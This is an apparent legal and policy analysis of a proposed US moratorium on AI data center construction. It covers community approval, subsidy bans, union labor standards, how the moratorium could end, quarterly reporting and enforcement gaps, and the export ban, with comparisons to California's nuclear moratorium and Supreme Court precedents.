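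No binding federal energy standard applies specifically to private data centers. The most similar bills would allow some environmental damage but limit it or make it more expensive. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 (S. 1475) and a House bill, H.R. 6179, would set emissions standards for the electricity data centers use and charge fees. Another House bill, H.R. 6983, would require data centers to generate their own power, with a set share from clean sources. Several other bills would improve data collection on water use.

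### Community approval

Clause (iii) requires that "communities that would be affected" by a data center "are empowered to approve or reject" its construction or upgrading. The Act doesn't specify how close a community has to be, who decides on its behalf or whether a simple majority is enough.

The town that contains the site is clearly affected. A neighboring town within earshot of the fans, a farming district that shares the aquifer, and a county that the new power lines cross are arguably affected too. If higher electricity prices count, a data center in northern Virginia could affect everyone in the PJM region.

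The result could depend on which communities get a vote. The host town usually collects the property tax, while its neighbors share the noise and traffic, so a vote limited to the host favors approval. Including more communities may give too many places a veto. If five communities each had an independent 80% chance of approving a project, the chance of all five approving it would be about 33%.

One model comes from Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city where Vantage is building a large data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle. The city agreed to help pay for the infrastructure through tax increment financing, in which a city borrows or promises money for roads and pipes and pays it back with the extra property tax from the new development. Opponents collected enough signatures to put a rule on the ballot, and voters approved it in April 2026. The city now needs voters' permission before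 it creates a tax district of this kind worth $10 million or more.

The rule clearly defines the threshold and who can vote, and it takes a major decision away from officials who may have negotiated with the developer in private. But it is narrower than clause (iii). Residents vote on the financing, so a company that pays for its own roads and pipes avoids the vote. People in neighboring towns have no say. The rule also came too late to stop the Vantage campus.

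Communities would probably reject many projects. In an August 2026 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll cited by Roll Call, 65% of respondents, including 52% of Republicans, said they would oppose an AI data center in their community. A developer could win over some opponents with money for schools or a promise of quiet equipment, since people who dislike data centers in general may feel differently about a specific offer.

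Upgrades would be harder to manage. If replacing old chips counts as an upgrade, an operator might need local permission every few years to keep its equipment current. A town could approve a data center, collect taxes from it for a decade and then refuse the next generation of servers, a risk lenders would notice before construction began.

A vote of the whole community has strong legal support. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that let an Ohio city's voters decide on zoning changes. A veto for only the nearest neighbors is legally riskier, because in *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912) the Court struck down an ordinance that let some property owners on a street decide how far back other owners had to build.

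State laws such as West Virginia's ban on local limits could also interfere with local approval. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal telecommunications law did not free cities from a state ban on offering phone service. Congress could avoid this problem by barring companies from building without local approval. West Virginia's law was designed to attract data centers, but it would then keep them out if it left no county with the authority to approve them.

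The nearest federal precedent is a 1982 nuclear waste law, under which a state can reject a federal waste repository but Congress can override the rejection. Nevada rejected the Yucca Mountain site in 2002, and Congress overrode the rejection within months. Clause (iii) does not provide for an override.

### Government subsidies

Clause (iv) bans any government subsidy for the "construction, upgrading, or operation" of a new or upgraded AI data center. State tax exemptions are the main target. More than 30 states exempt data centers from sales tax on some of what they buy, particularly servers. These exemptions are worth a lot to AI companies, which replace expensive chips every few years. Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission. Texas expected its exemption to cost about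 $1 billion in 2025.

The clause would also cover discounted land, local property tax abatements and probably Port Washington's kind of financing. Other benefits are harder to classify because the Act doesn't define "subsidy". For example, federal law lets most businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which greatly helps data centers but isn't specific to them. US trade law, which offers one possible definition, generally treats a benefit as a subsidy that justifies extra tariffs only if the government gives it to a specific company or industry. Virginia's exemption meets that test, but the general deduction does not.

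Universities often pay for research computing clusters with government grants, and clause (iv) makes no exception for these grants. If a cluster met the definition of an AI data center, Congress would have to forbid the grant in a later law or explain why it isn't a subsidy. Tax credits for clean power raise a similar problem, because a company might need them to afford electricity that helps it comply with clause (ii).

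Researchers disagree about how much these incentives affect where companies build. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of business incentives in general and concluded in 2018 that they change where a company builds in only 2% to 25% of cases. Data center companies may be unusually sensitive to taxes because they buy so much equipment and can serve customers from far away.

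Both estimates support a national ban on exemptions more strongly than a state ban. Virginia could lose projects to Ohio if it ended its exemption alone. Ending every state's exemption at once would give developers less reason to move, and states could keep the revenue, though some projects might still go abroad or become too expensive to build.

Congress cannot order Virginia to repeal its exemption. Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may not order states to pass laws or carry out federal programs. The Supreme Court derives this rule from the Constitution's division of power between the states and the federal government. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down part of a law that required states to either regulate radioactive waste or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background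 checks on gun buyers.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) is the closest case to clause (iv). A 1992 federal law prohibited most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey repealed parts of its own ban to legalize betting, and sports leagues sued. Supporters of the federal law argued that stopping states from acting was different from ordering them to act. The Court rejected the distinction because in both cases Congress was telling a state legislature what laws it could have. But the Court added that Congress could regulate sports betting directly.

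The wording of a later law would therefore matter. A provision such as "no state may exempt an AI data center from sales tax" would closely resemble the law in *Murphy*. Congress could instead bar any company that accepts a subsidy from operating a new AI data center. Virginia could keep its exemption, but a company that used it would break federal law. Where an exemption applied automatically, Congress could charge the company a federal tax equal to what it saved.

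This objection does not apply to clause (iv) itself, which imposes no requirements on states and only describes what a later law must achieve. Congress could also offer states money to repeal their exemptions. It has broad power to attach conditions to federal grants, although in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the Supreme Court ruled that threatening to withdraw all of a state's existing Medicaid funding was coercion. But a voluntary offer would not satisfy clause (iv) if any state turned it down.

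The anti-commandeering rule affects other parts of condition (C). Congress could forbid a company from building without a local vote, but it could not order a county to hold one. The rule also helps explain why the House ratepayer bill only requires states to consider a standard. The bill would amend a 1978 law that does the same. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), partly because states remained free to reject the federal standards.

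The GRID Act takes a milder approach to subsidies than the Moratorium Act. It would require companies and utilities to publish any discount, tax benefit or other incentive connected with a data center's utility service, along with an estimate of the savings. Voters could then judge whether the incentives were worthwhile. The Moratorium Act's reports would include a certification that each site had used no subsidies.

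### Union jobs

Clause (v) requires that a data center "creates union jobs with strong labor standards". It lists three of those standards:

- **Prevailing wages** are the usual pay for a trade in the area. The Department of Labor sets them for federal construction projects under the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931.
- **Registered apprenticeships** combine paid work with classroom training, and the federal government or a state agency approves each program.
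- **Project labor agreements** are contracts with unions that set pay, working conditions and ways to resolve disputes before hiring begins. They usually rule out strikes, and contractors often have to hire through the unions. Non-union firms can normally bid for the work but must follow the agreement.

A regulator could check compliance with all three fairly easily from payrolls, training records and contracts. The 2022 climate law already uses two of them, making many clean energy tax credits five times larger for projects that pay prevailing wages and use enough apprentices. Congress could not copy that approach for data centers because a tax credit would be a subsidy under clause (iv), so it would have to make the standards compulsory.

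That would go beyond most current law, which sets labor standards for projects the government pays for. Federal agencies, for example, generally have to use project labor agreements on construction contracts of $35 million or more. The GRID Act would extend the requirement to private construction, but only of power plants that serve data centers.

Most of the jobs at a data center are in construction. Virginia's auditors found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, which lasts 12 to 18 months. Once running, it employs about 50 people full time, about half of them contractors. The three standards in clause (v) mostly apply to construction, so they would cover the larger group of workers.

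The permanent jobs are harder to make into "union jobs" because federal labor law lets employees choose whether to have a union. Congress could require companies to stay neutral during a union campaign, but it could not ensure that technicians at a particular site would vote yes. To guarantee a union at every data center, Congress would have to change this basic principle of labor law.

Construction unions have good reason to like clause (v) on its own. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions, has welcomed data centers as a major source of work for electricians, pipefitters and other trades. Critics call these jobs temporary. The unions reply that all construction work is temporary, and that members can have long careers by moving from one site to the next. Those careers depend on a steady supply of new projects, so higher standards would do little for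 members if the other four clauses prevented most data centers from being built.

The evidence on what project labor agreements cost is mixed. A 2021 RAND study of subsidized housing in Los Angeles found that they raised construction costs by about 15%. Research on Massachusetts schools by Dale Belman and colleagues (2010) found no significant effect after accounting for differences between the projects. Even a 15% increase in construction costs would probably not stop many AI data centers, because chips and other computing equipment usually account for more than half of the total cost, and a labor agreement for the building site would not raise their price.

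## How would the moratorium end?

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to enact "1 or more laws" that "ensure" all of the Act's conditions on AI safety, workers and data centers (section 3(b)(1)). One of those laws would also have to expressly terminate the moratorium (section 3(b)(2)).

The U.S. Senate text joins these two requirements with "and", so both must be met. If Congress created an AI approval agency, protected jobs, shared out the industry's wealth and adopted all five rules for later data centers, but left out the sentence ending the moratorium, construction would still be illegal.

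Congress would probably need several laws over several years to meet the conditions. An express termination clause would give everyone the same end date. Without one, developers could start building as soon as they thought the last of those laws had passed, and courts would have to decide whether they were right.

The clause would end only "the moratorium under this subsection". The Department of Energy's quarterly reports and the export ban are in other parts of the Act, so they would continue unless Congress repealed them too.

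### Who decides whether a law "ensures" a result?

The Act names no official, agency or court to certify that the conditions have been met, which leaves unclear who would decide how strictly to read the word "ensure." Congress could never meet the conditions on workers and the environment under a strict reading, but any serious attempt might be enough under a loose one.

In practice, Congress would decide when the moratorium ends by passing the termination clause. Suppose it enacted a retraining program, called this a policy to prevent job displacement, and declared the moratorium over. A union might sue, arguing that retraining doesn't prevent displacement and that the moratorium is still in force. Even if the union could show that it had a right to sue, the judge would almost certainly follow the new law, which plainly allows construction, rather than the old one with its vague standard.

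Congress could instead let someone else decide when the moratorium ends. For example, a later law could end it on the day the Secretary of Labor certifies that job protections are working. The Supreme Court has long allowed this kind of arrangement. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), it upheld a tariff law that let the president suspend duty-free imports after finding that another country's tariffs were unreasonable.

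### What happens if Congress ignores the conditions?

Congress could end the moratorium without meeting the conditions, although the Act's wording suggests otherwise:

| What Congress enacts | Meets the Act's test? | Does the moratorium end? |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition, with a termination clause | Yes | Yes |
| Every condition, without a termination clause | No | Probably not |
| Some conditions, with a termination clause | No | Yes |
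| A repeal of the Act, with no conditions | No | Yes |

If Congress meets every condition and ends the halt, the Act works as its sponsors intend, and companies can build under the new rules.

Congress might instead agree on provisions on AI testing and electricity bills, give up on sharing wealth, and end the moratorium. That would not meet the Act's conditions, but the new law would have the same legal authority as the Act, and when two federal laws conflict, the later one prevails. Careful drafters would state that the moratorium ends "notwithstanding" those conditions, leaving little room for dispute.

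A repeal would be even simpler, because Congress could abolish the whole Act, including the reports and the export ban, in one sentence and without replacing it.

The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, makes the moratorium sound more secure than it is by saying it "shall not be lifted" until Congress passes the required legislation. The bill contains no such provision, and such a provision would not bind a later Congress.

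### One Congress cannot bind the next

William Blackstone, the English legal writer, stated in 1765 the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Chief Justice John Marshall repeated it in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), but the Court in that case stopped Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had sold, because the Constitution protects contracts. A legislature can therefore repeal an old law but can't always cancel rights that people acquired under it.

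In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a law that had "perpetually" dedicated Rock Creek Park in Washington as a public park. Congress later allowed a fire station there, and neighbors sued and lost.

The most useful case for interpreting the Act is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), because it involved a law that required later Congresses to use express words. Under an 1871 statute, a repeal does not change the penalties for earlier crimes "unless the repealing Act shall so expressly provide". In 2010, Congress reduced the minimum sentences for many crack cocaine offenses but did not say whether the change applied to people who had already committed their crimes. One of these people, Corey Hill, had sold 53 grams of crack in 2007. When a judge sentenced him in December 2010, the minimum was ten years under the old law and five under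 the new one.

The Court ruled five to four that the lower minimum applied. It explained that a later Congress can repeal an earlier statute, modify it or exempt a new law from it, "either expressly or by implication as it chooses". It also relied on *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), in which it had refused to make Congress use "magical passwords" to depart from an earlier law on administrative hearings.

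Four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court thought Hill should get the longer sentence, but Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for them in dissent, agreed that such requirements for express words are ineffective. All nine justices therefore accepted the principle that would let Congress end the moratorium however it chose.

Section 3(b)(2) still has some effect under *Dorsey*, because the Court required the "plain import" or "fair implication" of the new law to be clear. If Congress met every condition but left out the termination clause, a developer would have a weak argument that rules for new data centers imply permission to build them. The Act expects Congress to write those rules while the halt is still in force. The argument would be much stronger if the new law allowed construction to "begin on January 1, 2029".

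A spending bill could also leave it unclear whether the moratorium applied, for example if Congress funded an AI data center at a military base without mentioning it. Courts are especially reluctant to find that a spending provision has repealed another law without saying so, and in 2020 two federal appeals courts disagreed about a similar problem. A 2009 law required any new exemption from the Freedom of Information Act to cite a particular section. Congress then renewed a spending provision that restricted the release of gun-tracing data, without including the citation. The Ninth Circuit held that the provision did not qualify as an exemption, and weeks later the Second Circuit held that it did.

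The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Dead-Hand Control and “Magical Passwords”*, a legal scholar's analysis of the dispute, defends requiring a new law to use express words to change an older one as a modest burden. The requirement makes lawmakers notice the older law and helps judges reconcile the two, and an ordinary majority can still change the older law. This is a good defense of the termination clause, but it would not justify reading the lifting conditions as limits on what later Congresses may enact, because those conditions concern the substance of major laws rather than a few words. They are better read as describing only when the moratorium would end under the Act's own terms.

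### What the conditions would accomplish

Under these conditions, construction stays illegal if Congress does nothing. Ending the moratorium would take a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators could keep the moratorium in place even if everyone else in Congress wanted to end it. The House ratepayer bill stalled this way in September, with 57 votes.

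This default would give the Act's supporters a strong bargaining position. AI companies would lose money every month the halt continued, so they would have a reason to accept rules they now oppose. The conditions are in effect an opening demand, and the supporters could accept less.

But the conditions give no leverage over people who are happy with the halt. A senator whose voters don't want data centers could vote against every safeguard, since construction would stay frozen if the safeguards failed. The Act can't make Congress draft the later laws, hold votes on them or finish by a deadline. It also can't stop supporters from trading away the moratorium for something unrelated, perhaps in one sentence of a must-pass defense bill.

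### Pauses tied to dates and events

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the halt a "reasonable pause", and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office calls it a "temporary prohibition". The Washington Examiner more accurately described it as a moratorium "of unspecified length".

The findings in section 2 of the Act quote the 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months. They also quote the later statement from Hinton, Bengio and others, which called for a pause until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. The Act's moratorium would likewise last until certain conditions are met, whereas New York's pause is set at one year.

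If a pause lasts until a specific event happens, rather than until a set date, it avoids the risk of ending before anyone has solved the problem, but it may never end.

California has the best-known example of the second kind. In 1976, it stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. The halt is still in force 50 years later.

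California's law is clearer than the Act about who decides. The state's Energy Commission must find that the federal government has approved a demonstrated disposal technology and report that finding to the legislature. Either house has 100 legislative days to reject it. If the commission repeats the finding, the legislature has another 100 days to void it by statute. Congress could not copy the one-house veto, because the Supreme Court struck down a federal version in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

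The condition requires the technology to exist but does not require a working disposal facility, according to the statute's text on LegalFix, a legal reference site.

The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison challenged the halt in 1978. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *PG&E v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The Court held that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but states could decide whether nuclear power made economic sense. California had argued that without permanent disposal, storage pools could fill up and force reactors to close, which would make their electricity unpredictably expensive. The decision has little bearing on the Act, because Congress can legislate in fields reserved for the federal government.

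The Court also let the utilities sue before they had applied to build anything. A nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and the utilities would otherwise have had to spend millions of dollars hoping the halt would end in time. Data centers take much less time to build, but their developers would face the same problem under the Act.

The federal government was supposed to start taking the waste by 1998, but its plan for a repository at Yucca Mountain ran into technical, legal and management problems. The Energy Commission has never found that the condition is met, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' June 2026 analysis, *AB 2647*.

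In 1982, the Senate voted to add a sentence to a nuclear waste bill stating that the bill itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House removed the sentence. Congress could try to end the AI moratorium in the same way, by declaring that a weak law "ensures" everything the Act requires, though this time it would be interpreting a condition it had written itself.

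AI's demand for electricity has helped reopen the debate over California's nuclear ban. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) described a bill that would have let the state approve newer reactor designs. ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported that lawmakers soon reduced the bill to a study. The governor signed that version on 30 September 2026. The commission has until 1 January 2028 to finish the study, which must recommend any changes to the ban, according to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026).

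Supporters and critics disagree about whether California's halt on new nuclear plants has worked. Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) praises the state for requiring a waste solution before new plants, after decades in which the federal government had allowed plants to be built before there was one. The Independent Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, calls the halt a "de facto ban". Both descriptions are fair, since the law has kept new plants from being built and so avoided the waste they would have produced.

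It is harder to know how many nuclear plants California would have built without its moratorium. Utilities largely stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, even in states with no moratorium, because of high costs and slower growth in demand. AI companies are trying to build data centers as fast as they can, so the Act would have a much larger immediate effect than California's moratorium did.

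California also exempted certain plants. Reactors already under construction at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre went into service between 1983 and 1986. The Act, by contrast, would stop partly built data centers.

The Act has one advantage over California's law because Congress could meet the Act's conditions itself, while California has to wait for the federal government, which has little reason to hurry for the state's sake. But California's condition depends on a single technical question that experts can answer, while the Act's conditions require political agreement on several of the most divisive issues in the country.

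Congress could combine the two approaches by ending the moratorium when it met the conditions or after three years, whichever came first. Developers could then plan for the latest possible date, and the government could better defend against takings claims. But the Act's supporters would lose much of their leverage, because AI companies could wait out the three years instead of negotiating.

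## What would be reported, and how would the Act be enforced?

Section 3(c) of the Act would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress quarterly reports on every AI data center, including existing ones, and to publish them on the department's website. The section would also give the Secretary powers to investigate, but the Act sets no penalty for building during the halt.

### The eleven items

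The U.S. Senate text lists eleven items that the reports must include for each site:

| Subject | Required items |
|---|---|
| Money and contracts | "Financial vehicles" involved in running the site; agreements on land or utilities, or with government bodies |
| Energy, water and emissions | Energy use and infrastructure needs; water use; greenhouse gas emissions on and off site, with air quality readings from the site's boundary |
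| Noise, heat and chemicals | Noise levels; wastewater and heat output; cooling chemicals |
| Pay and jobs | Wages and benefits; numbers of temporary and permanent jobs |
| Subsidies | A certification that the site has used none |

Neighbors and local officials would learn a lot from these reports, but the Act doesn't explain how to measure most of the items. For example, "water usage" could mean only the water used on site or could include off-site use. The figure for off-site emissions depends on whether a company may subtract the solar power it buys under contract. The Act doesn't define "financial vehicles" either. The term would probably cover the arrangement through which Meta and Blue Owl's funds share ownership of Hyperion, and perhaps ordinary bank loans.

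The air quality readings are an odd match for greenhouse gases because monitors at a site's boundary usually measure pollutants that harm people nearby, such as the benzene that oil refineries must track under federal rules. The Act requires the results of this monitoring to be reported but does not require anyone to install the monitors.

The certification that no subsidies were used is the hardest item to comply with because, unlike the subsidy condition for lifting the moratorium, it covers existing sites. Many of these have had state tax breaks, so their owners could not truthfully sign it. They would have good reason to refuse, since lying to a federal agency is a crime.

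The words "has not utilized any" suggest that the certification covers the site's whole history, but an owner might argue that it covers only the quarter in question, because the items are "for the period covered by the report". The Act doesn't specify who must certify this or what happens if nobody can. A list of the subsidies each site had received would be more useful, and owners could provide it honestly.

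### Why the data are scarce

The Energy Department could not write these reports from the data it has. National estimates of data centers' electricity use come from models. Smith and colleagues, for example, started with shipments of computing equipment and estimated how much power the devices and their cooling would use. This method can produce a national total but not the amount of electricity a particular building used last quarter.

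Estimates of the energy that individual uses of AI need are also uncertain. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a policy report that calls for mandatory reporting, cites estimates from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours for one chatbot query.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistics agency, approached 50 data centers as part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings and got nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service. The others did not reply, gave incomplete answers or did not meet the study's criteria. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that the agency would need a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation to publish valid statistics.

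In 2024, EIA began a survey of cryptocurrency mines under an emergency procedure that avoided the usual public comment periods. Companies faced legal penalties for not answering. A trade association and a Bitcoin mining company sued in Texas, and a judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day. EIA then agreed to end the survey and destroy the data.

Texas had a similar problem with its own survey of water and power use. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reported that fewer than a third of the companies responded. The state received answers from 28 companies about 92 facilities, some of them still in development. A Republican state representative told the hearing that bad data meant a bad study.

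Water utilities know how much water their customers use, but they usually combine data centers with other customers in the figures they report. Their contracts with data centers can also restrict what they disclose, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some sewage authorities don't have enough information about the wastewater that data centers send them.

On 25 March 2026, the day Sanders introduced his bill, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, for which it had identified 196 companies to survey. In a letter to Sen. Elizabeth Warren two weeks later, EIA (2026) said it planned to develop a mandatory national survey after further pilots.

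On 27 November, EIA proposed an annual survey of data centers with at least 1 MW of computing capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that the agency expected 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours. The notice did not specify whether companies would have to answer. Public comments are due by 26 January 2027.

This survey would not replace the Act's reports, because it covers only energy and related features of the sites, and EIA would publish only totals. The law that keeps individual answers confidential would probably prevent the department from reusing them in public reports on each site, so the department would have to collect the same information again.

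Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Getting approval takes at least 90 to 120 days and often much longer. The Moratorium Act does not exempt the department from this requirement and sets no deadline for the first report, so the department would struggle to produce a complete report in the first quarter after enactment.

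### Subpoenas, questions and inspections

The Secretary "may obtain and verify information" about the moratorium and the reports. The Act lists four ways to do this: subpoenas, written questions, inspections and conditions on future permits. Because the wording is "may", the Secretary can decide whether to use them.

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. If a company refuses to comply, an agency normally has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Courts usually enforce a subpoena if the agency has authority over the subject and the demand is relevant and reasonably specific. The Supreme Court set out this test in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). A company that disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt.

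Inspectors could also visit sites, but they might need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety inspectors could not enter a business without one if the owner objected. They could get a warrant by showing that they had chosen the business under a reasonable inspection plan, even if they had no evidence of a violation there.

These powers would matter most for finding upgrades, because a company can replace its old chips with faster ones without anyone outside seeing it. The Secretary could look for such upgrades by demanding purchase records and comparing them with what inspectors found in the racks. New buildings are easier to detect, and Epoch AI already uses satellite images to track large sites.

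### Which permits could the Secretary withhold?

The fourth power, "conditioning future permitting on compliance", is probably weaker than it sounds. A large data center needs many permits, but few, if any, normally come from the Energy Department. The department approves exports of electricity and natural gas and power lines that cross the national border, and most data centers need neither kind of approval.

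Local governments usually issue building permits, and state or local agencies issue most air pollution permits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army Corps of Engineers handles most permits to fill wetlands, and 47 states run their own permit programs for discharges into rivers and lakes. The Corps issued 21 individual permits for data centers between 2009 and July 2026.

The Act gives the Secretary of Energy the power over permits but does not direct other federal agencies to withhold theirs. The Secretary also could not order a state or county to withhold permits, because of the anti-commandeering rule. The department would have more influence over a company that wanted to lease department land or borrow from its loan programs, although a lease or a loan is not obviously a "permit".

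### What the Act leaves out

The Act requires the Secretary to report, but it does not directly require operators to provide the information. If operators didn't volunteer it, the department would have to send them subpoenas or written questions every quarter. The Congressional Research Service notes that a 1974 law allows fines for businesses that fail to provide energy information the government requires. The maximum was $12,937 per violation in 2024. That law could help the department collect energy data, but it would be much less useful for data on wages, noise or land deals.

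The Act also provides no money for the reports and imposes no fees. The department would have to pay for inspectors, lawyers and quarterly data collection from its existing budget unless Congress gave it more.

The Act also does not protect trade secrets. Operators sometimes treat the chemicals in their cooling systems as proprietary. Electricity use may be more sensitive, because competitors could use it to estimate how much computing power a company has. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets that it had promised to keep confidential. Operators would have a weaker claim than Monsanto because the Act makes no such promise. But it might help their claim that the Secretary could compel them to hand over information, whereas Monsanto had chosen to submit its data so that it could sell pesticides.

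The Act's most important omission is a penalty for breaking the moratorium. Building would be illegal, but the Act does not make it a crime or set a fine, and federal law has no general offense of violating a statute. The export ban differs because existing export law already has penalties.

### What the government could still do

The Justice Department could ask a judge for an injunction ordering work to stop, and it would have a good chance of getting one even though the Act doesn't mention injunctions. In *United States v. Republic Steel* (1960), the Supreme Court let the government seek an injunction against companies whose waste was obstructing a river, although the law they had broken did not expressly provide for one.

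Courts can stop even expensive projects. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court blocked the completion of a dam that had already cost more than $100 million, because the dam threatened an endangered fish and the Endangered Species Act plainly prohibited that. The moratorium would prohibit a new 100 MW AI campus just as plainly. A case about replacement chips would be harder to decide, because the Act does not define "upgrading".

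A company that ignored an injunction could face heavy fines for contempt, but it would risk little before a judge issued one. It might also keep the benefit of work it had finished, because the Act bans construction and upgrading but not operation. A company that had secretly installed new chips, for example, could argue that it was free to use them. A judge might order the company to remove or disconnect the chips, but the Act doesn't provide for this.

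The largest developers would probably obey the moratorium anyway. A campus that costs billions of dollars needs lenders, insurers and contractors, and few of them would want to join a project that a court could stop at any time. Evasion is more likely at existing sites, where a company can upgrade its equipment a few racks at a time.

Enforcement would also depend on the president. The Moratorium Act has no provision that lets citizens sue over violations. The Endangered Species Act does, and a law student and others used it to bring *TVA v. Hill*. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), courts have rarely let private parties enforce a federal law unless Congress clearly gave them that right, so neighbors of an illegal construction site would probably have to wait for the Justice Department to act.

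The department might not act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the current administration's AI plan calls for a "rapid buildout" of data centers. Even if a president signed the Act, the next one might oppose it. Penalties would not fully solve this problem. A 2024 law threatened large fines for app stores that carried TikTok while it remained under Chinese control, but President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for most of 2025.

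Citizens would have a better chance of enforcing the reporting duty. Courts can order an agency to take a specific action the law requires, and in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue over information a law entitled them to see. A judge could order the Secretary to publish a missing report, although the department could use the lack of a deadline for the first report as an excuse for delay.

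### Durbin's reporting bill

Sen. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill on the same day as Sanders that fills many of these gaps. S. 4213, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would not stop any construction. It deals only with reporting:

| | Moratorium Act | S. 4213 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Secretary of Energy | Data center operators |
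| Which sites | AI data centers | Data centers with peak demand of at least 25 MW |
| How often | Quarterly | Yearly |
| First report | No deadline | Within a year of enactment |
| Subjects | Eleven items, including wages and contracts | Mainly energy and water |
| What the public sees | Details of each site | Regional totals, without proprietary information |
| Fine for not reporting | None | $20,000 a day under the federal program |
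| Funding | None | Fees on operators |

Durbin's bill applies whether or not a site runs AI. It would cover the 60 MW air-cooled cloud site that the Moratorium Act might miss, but not a 5 MW site that runs AI models at scale.

Operators would have to report their monthly energy and water use, along with projections for at least the next five years. Anyone planning a new data center of at least 25 MW would also have to submit projections. Local governments could request the reports on sites that affected them, but the public would see only totals.

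Operators would normally report to the states. They would report to the federal government only in states without a program to collect the information, and the $20,000 fine would apply only to those operators. States with their own programs could impose fines but would not have to. A state that wanted to attract data centers could therefore collect the reports without penalizing companies that failed to file them.

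The federal fine also requires negligence, so an operator that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay. The fine would still be a strong incentive to report. The cost estimate that Voltgrid News reported for EIA's proposed survey works out to about $827 per response. Durbin's reports would probably take longer to prepare, but one day's fine is about 24 times that amount.

The same fine would do much less to enforce a moratorium. A company fined $20,000 a day would pay $7.3 million a year, which is trivial next to the cost of a large AI campus. Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act is a better model for a penalty that could stop construction. It would fine new data centers that break its power supply rules at least $1 million a day.

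## What would the export ban cover?

Section 4 of the Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit sending computing hardware abroad for AI uses, unless the destination country has laws comparable to those required to lift the moratorium. Probably no country would qualify for this exception. The ban would start on the day of enactment, before the United States had such laws itself.

The moratorium and the export ban together would leave NVIDIA and other makers of AI chips with few legal customers. US companies could not install the chips in new or upgraded AI data centers, and most foreign companies could not buy them for any AI data center. The chipmakers could still sell parts for repairs in the United States and supply sites too small to count as AI data centers.

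### Hardware, uses and transactions

The U.S. Senate text defines "computing infrastructure hardware" as semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product that contains integrated circuits. The text mentions computers, networking equipment and data storage systems, but the definition also includes phones, cars and washing machines because they contain integrated circuits.

The ban applies only to hardware for use "in an artificial intelligence data center" or "otherwise in the training or deployment of artificial intelligence models at scale". An American company could therefore sell laptops to a French school, but it could not sell a security camera or an air conditioner with a chip in it to an AI data center in France, even though neither product runs AI models.

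The second use has no obvious limit. Many new cars run AI models that help the driver, and running them in a million cars might count as deployment "at scale". A court would probably reject that reading, because the heading of section 4 refers to "computing infrastructure", but exporters would still have to guess where the limit was.

The first use also has a gap, because section 3(a) defines "artificial intelligence data center" only for "this section" and section 4's own definitions don't include the term. Courts usually presume that a term means the same thing throughout a law, so a judge would probably apply the section 3 definition, but an exporter could still argue for the ordinary meaning. The difference would matter for a 30 MW immersion-cooled cryptocurrency mine in Norway, which meets the section 3 definition but which few people would call an AI data center. Changing "this section"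 to "this Act" in section 3(a) would fix the problem.

The Act borrows the names of three kinds of transaction from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code defines them roughly as follows:

- **Export** means sending an item out of the United States.
- **Reexport** means sending it from one foreign country to another.
- **In-country transfer** means changing its end use or end user within the same foreign country.

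The ban on in-country transfers would affect hardware already abroad. A German company could keep running its AI servers but could not sell them to another German company for the same purpose. A German university could not switch a cluster from climate research to training AI models at scale.

The definitions of export and reexport also include giving a foreign person technology or source code related to an item. Read literally, the ban might stop NVIDIA from showing chip designs to some of its foreign engineers in California. That reading seems unlikely to succeed, because section 4 is about hardware going to other countries.

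### Would any country qualify?

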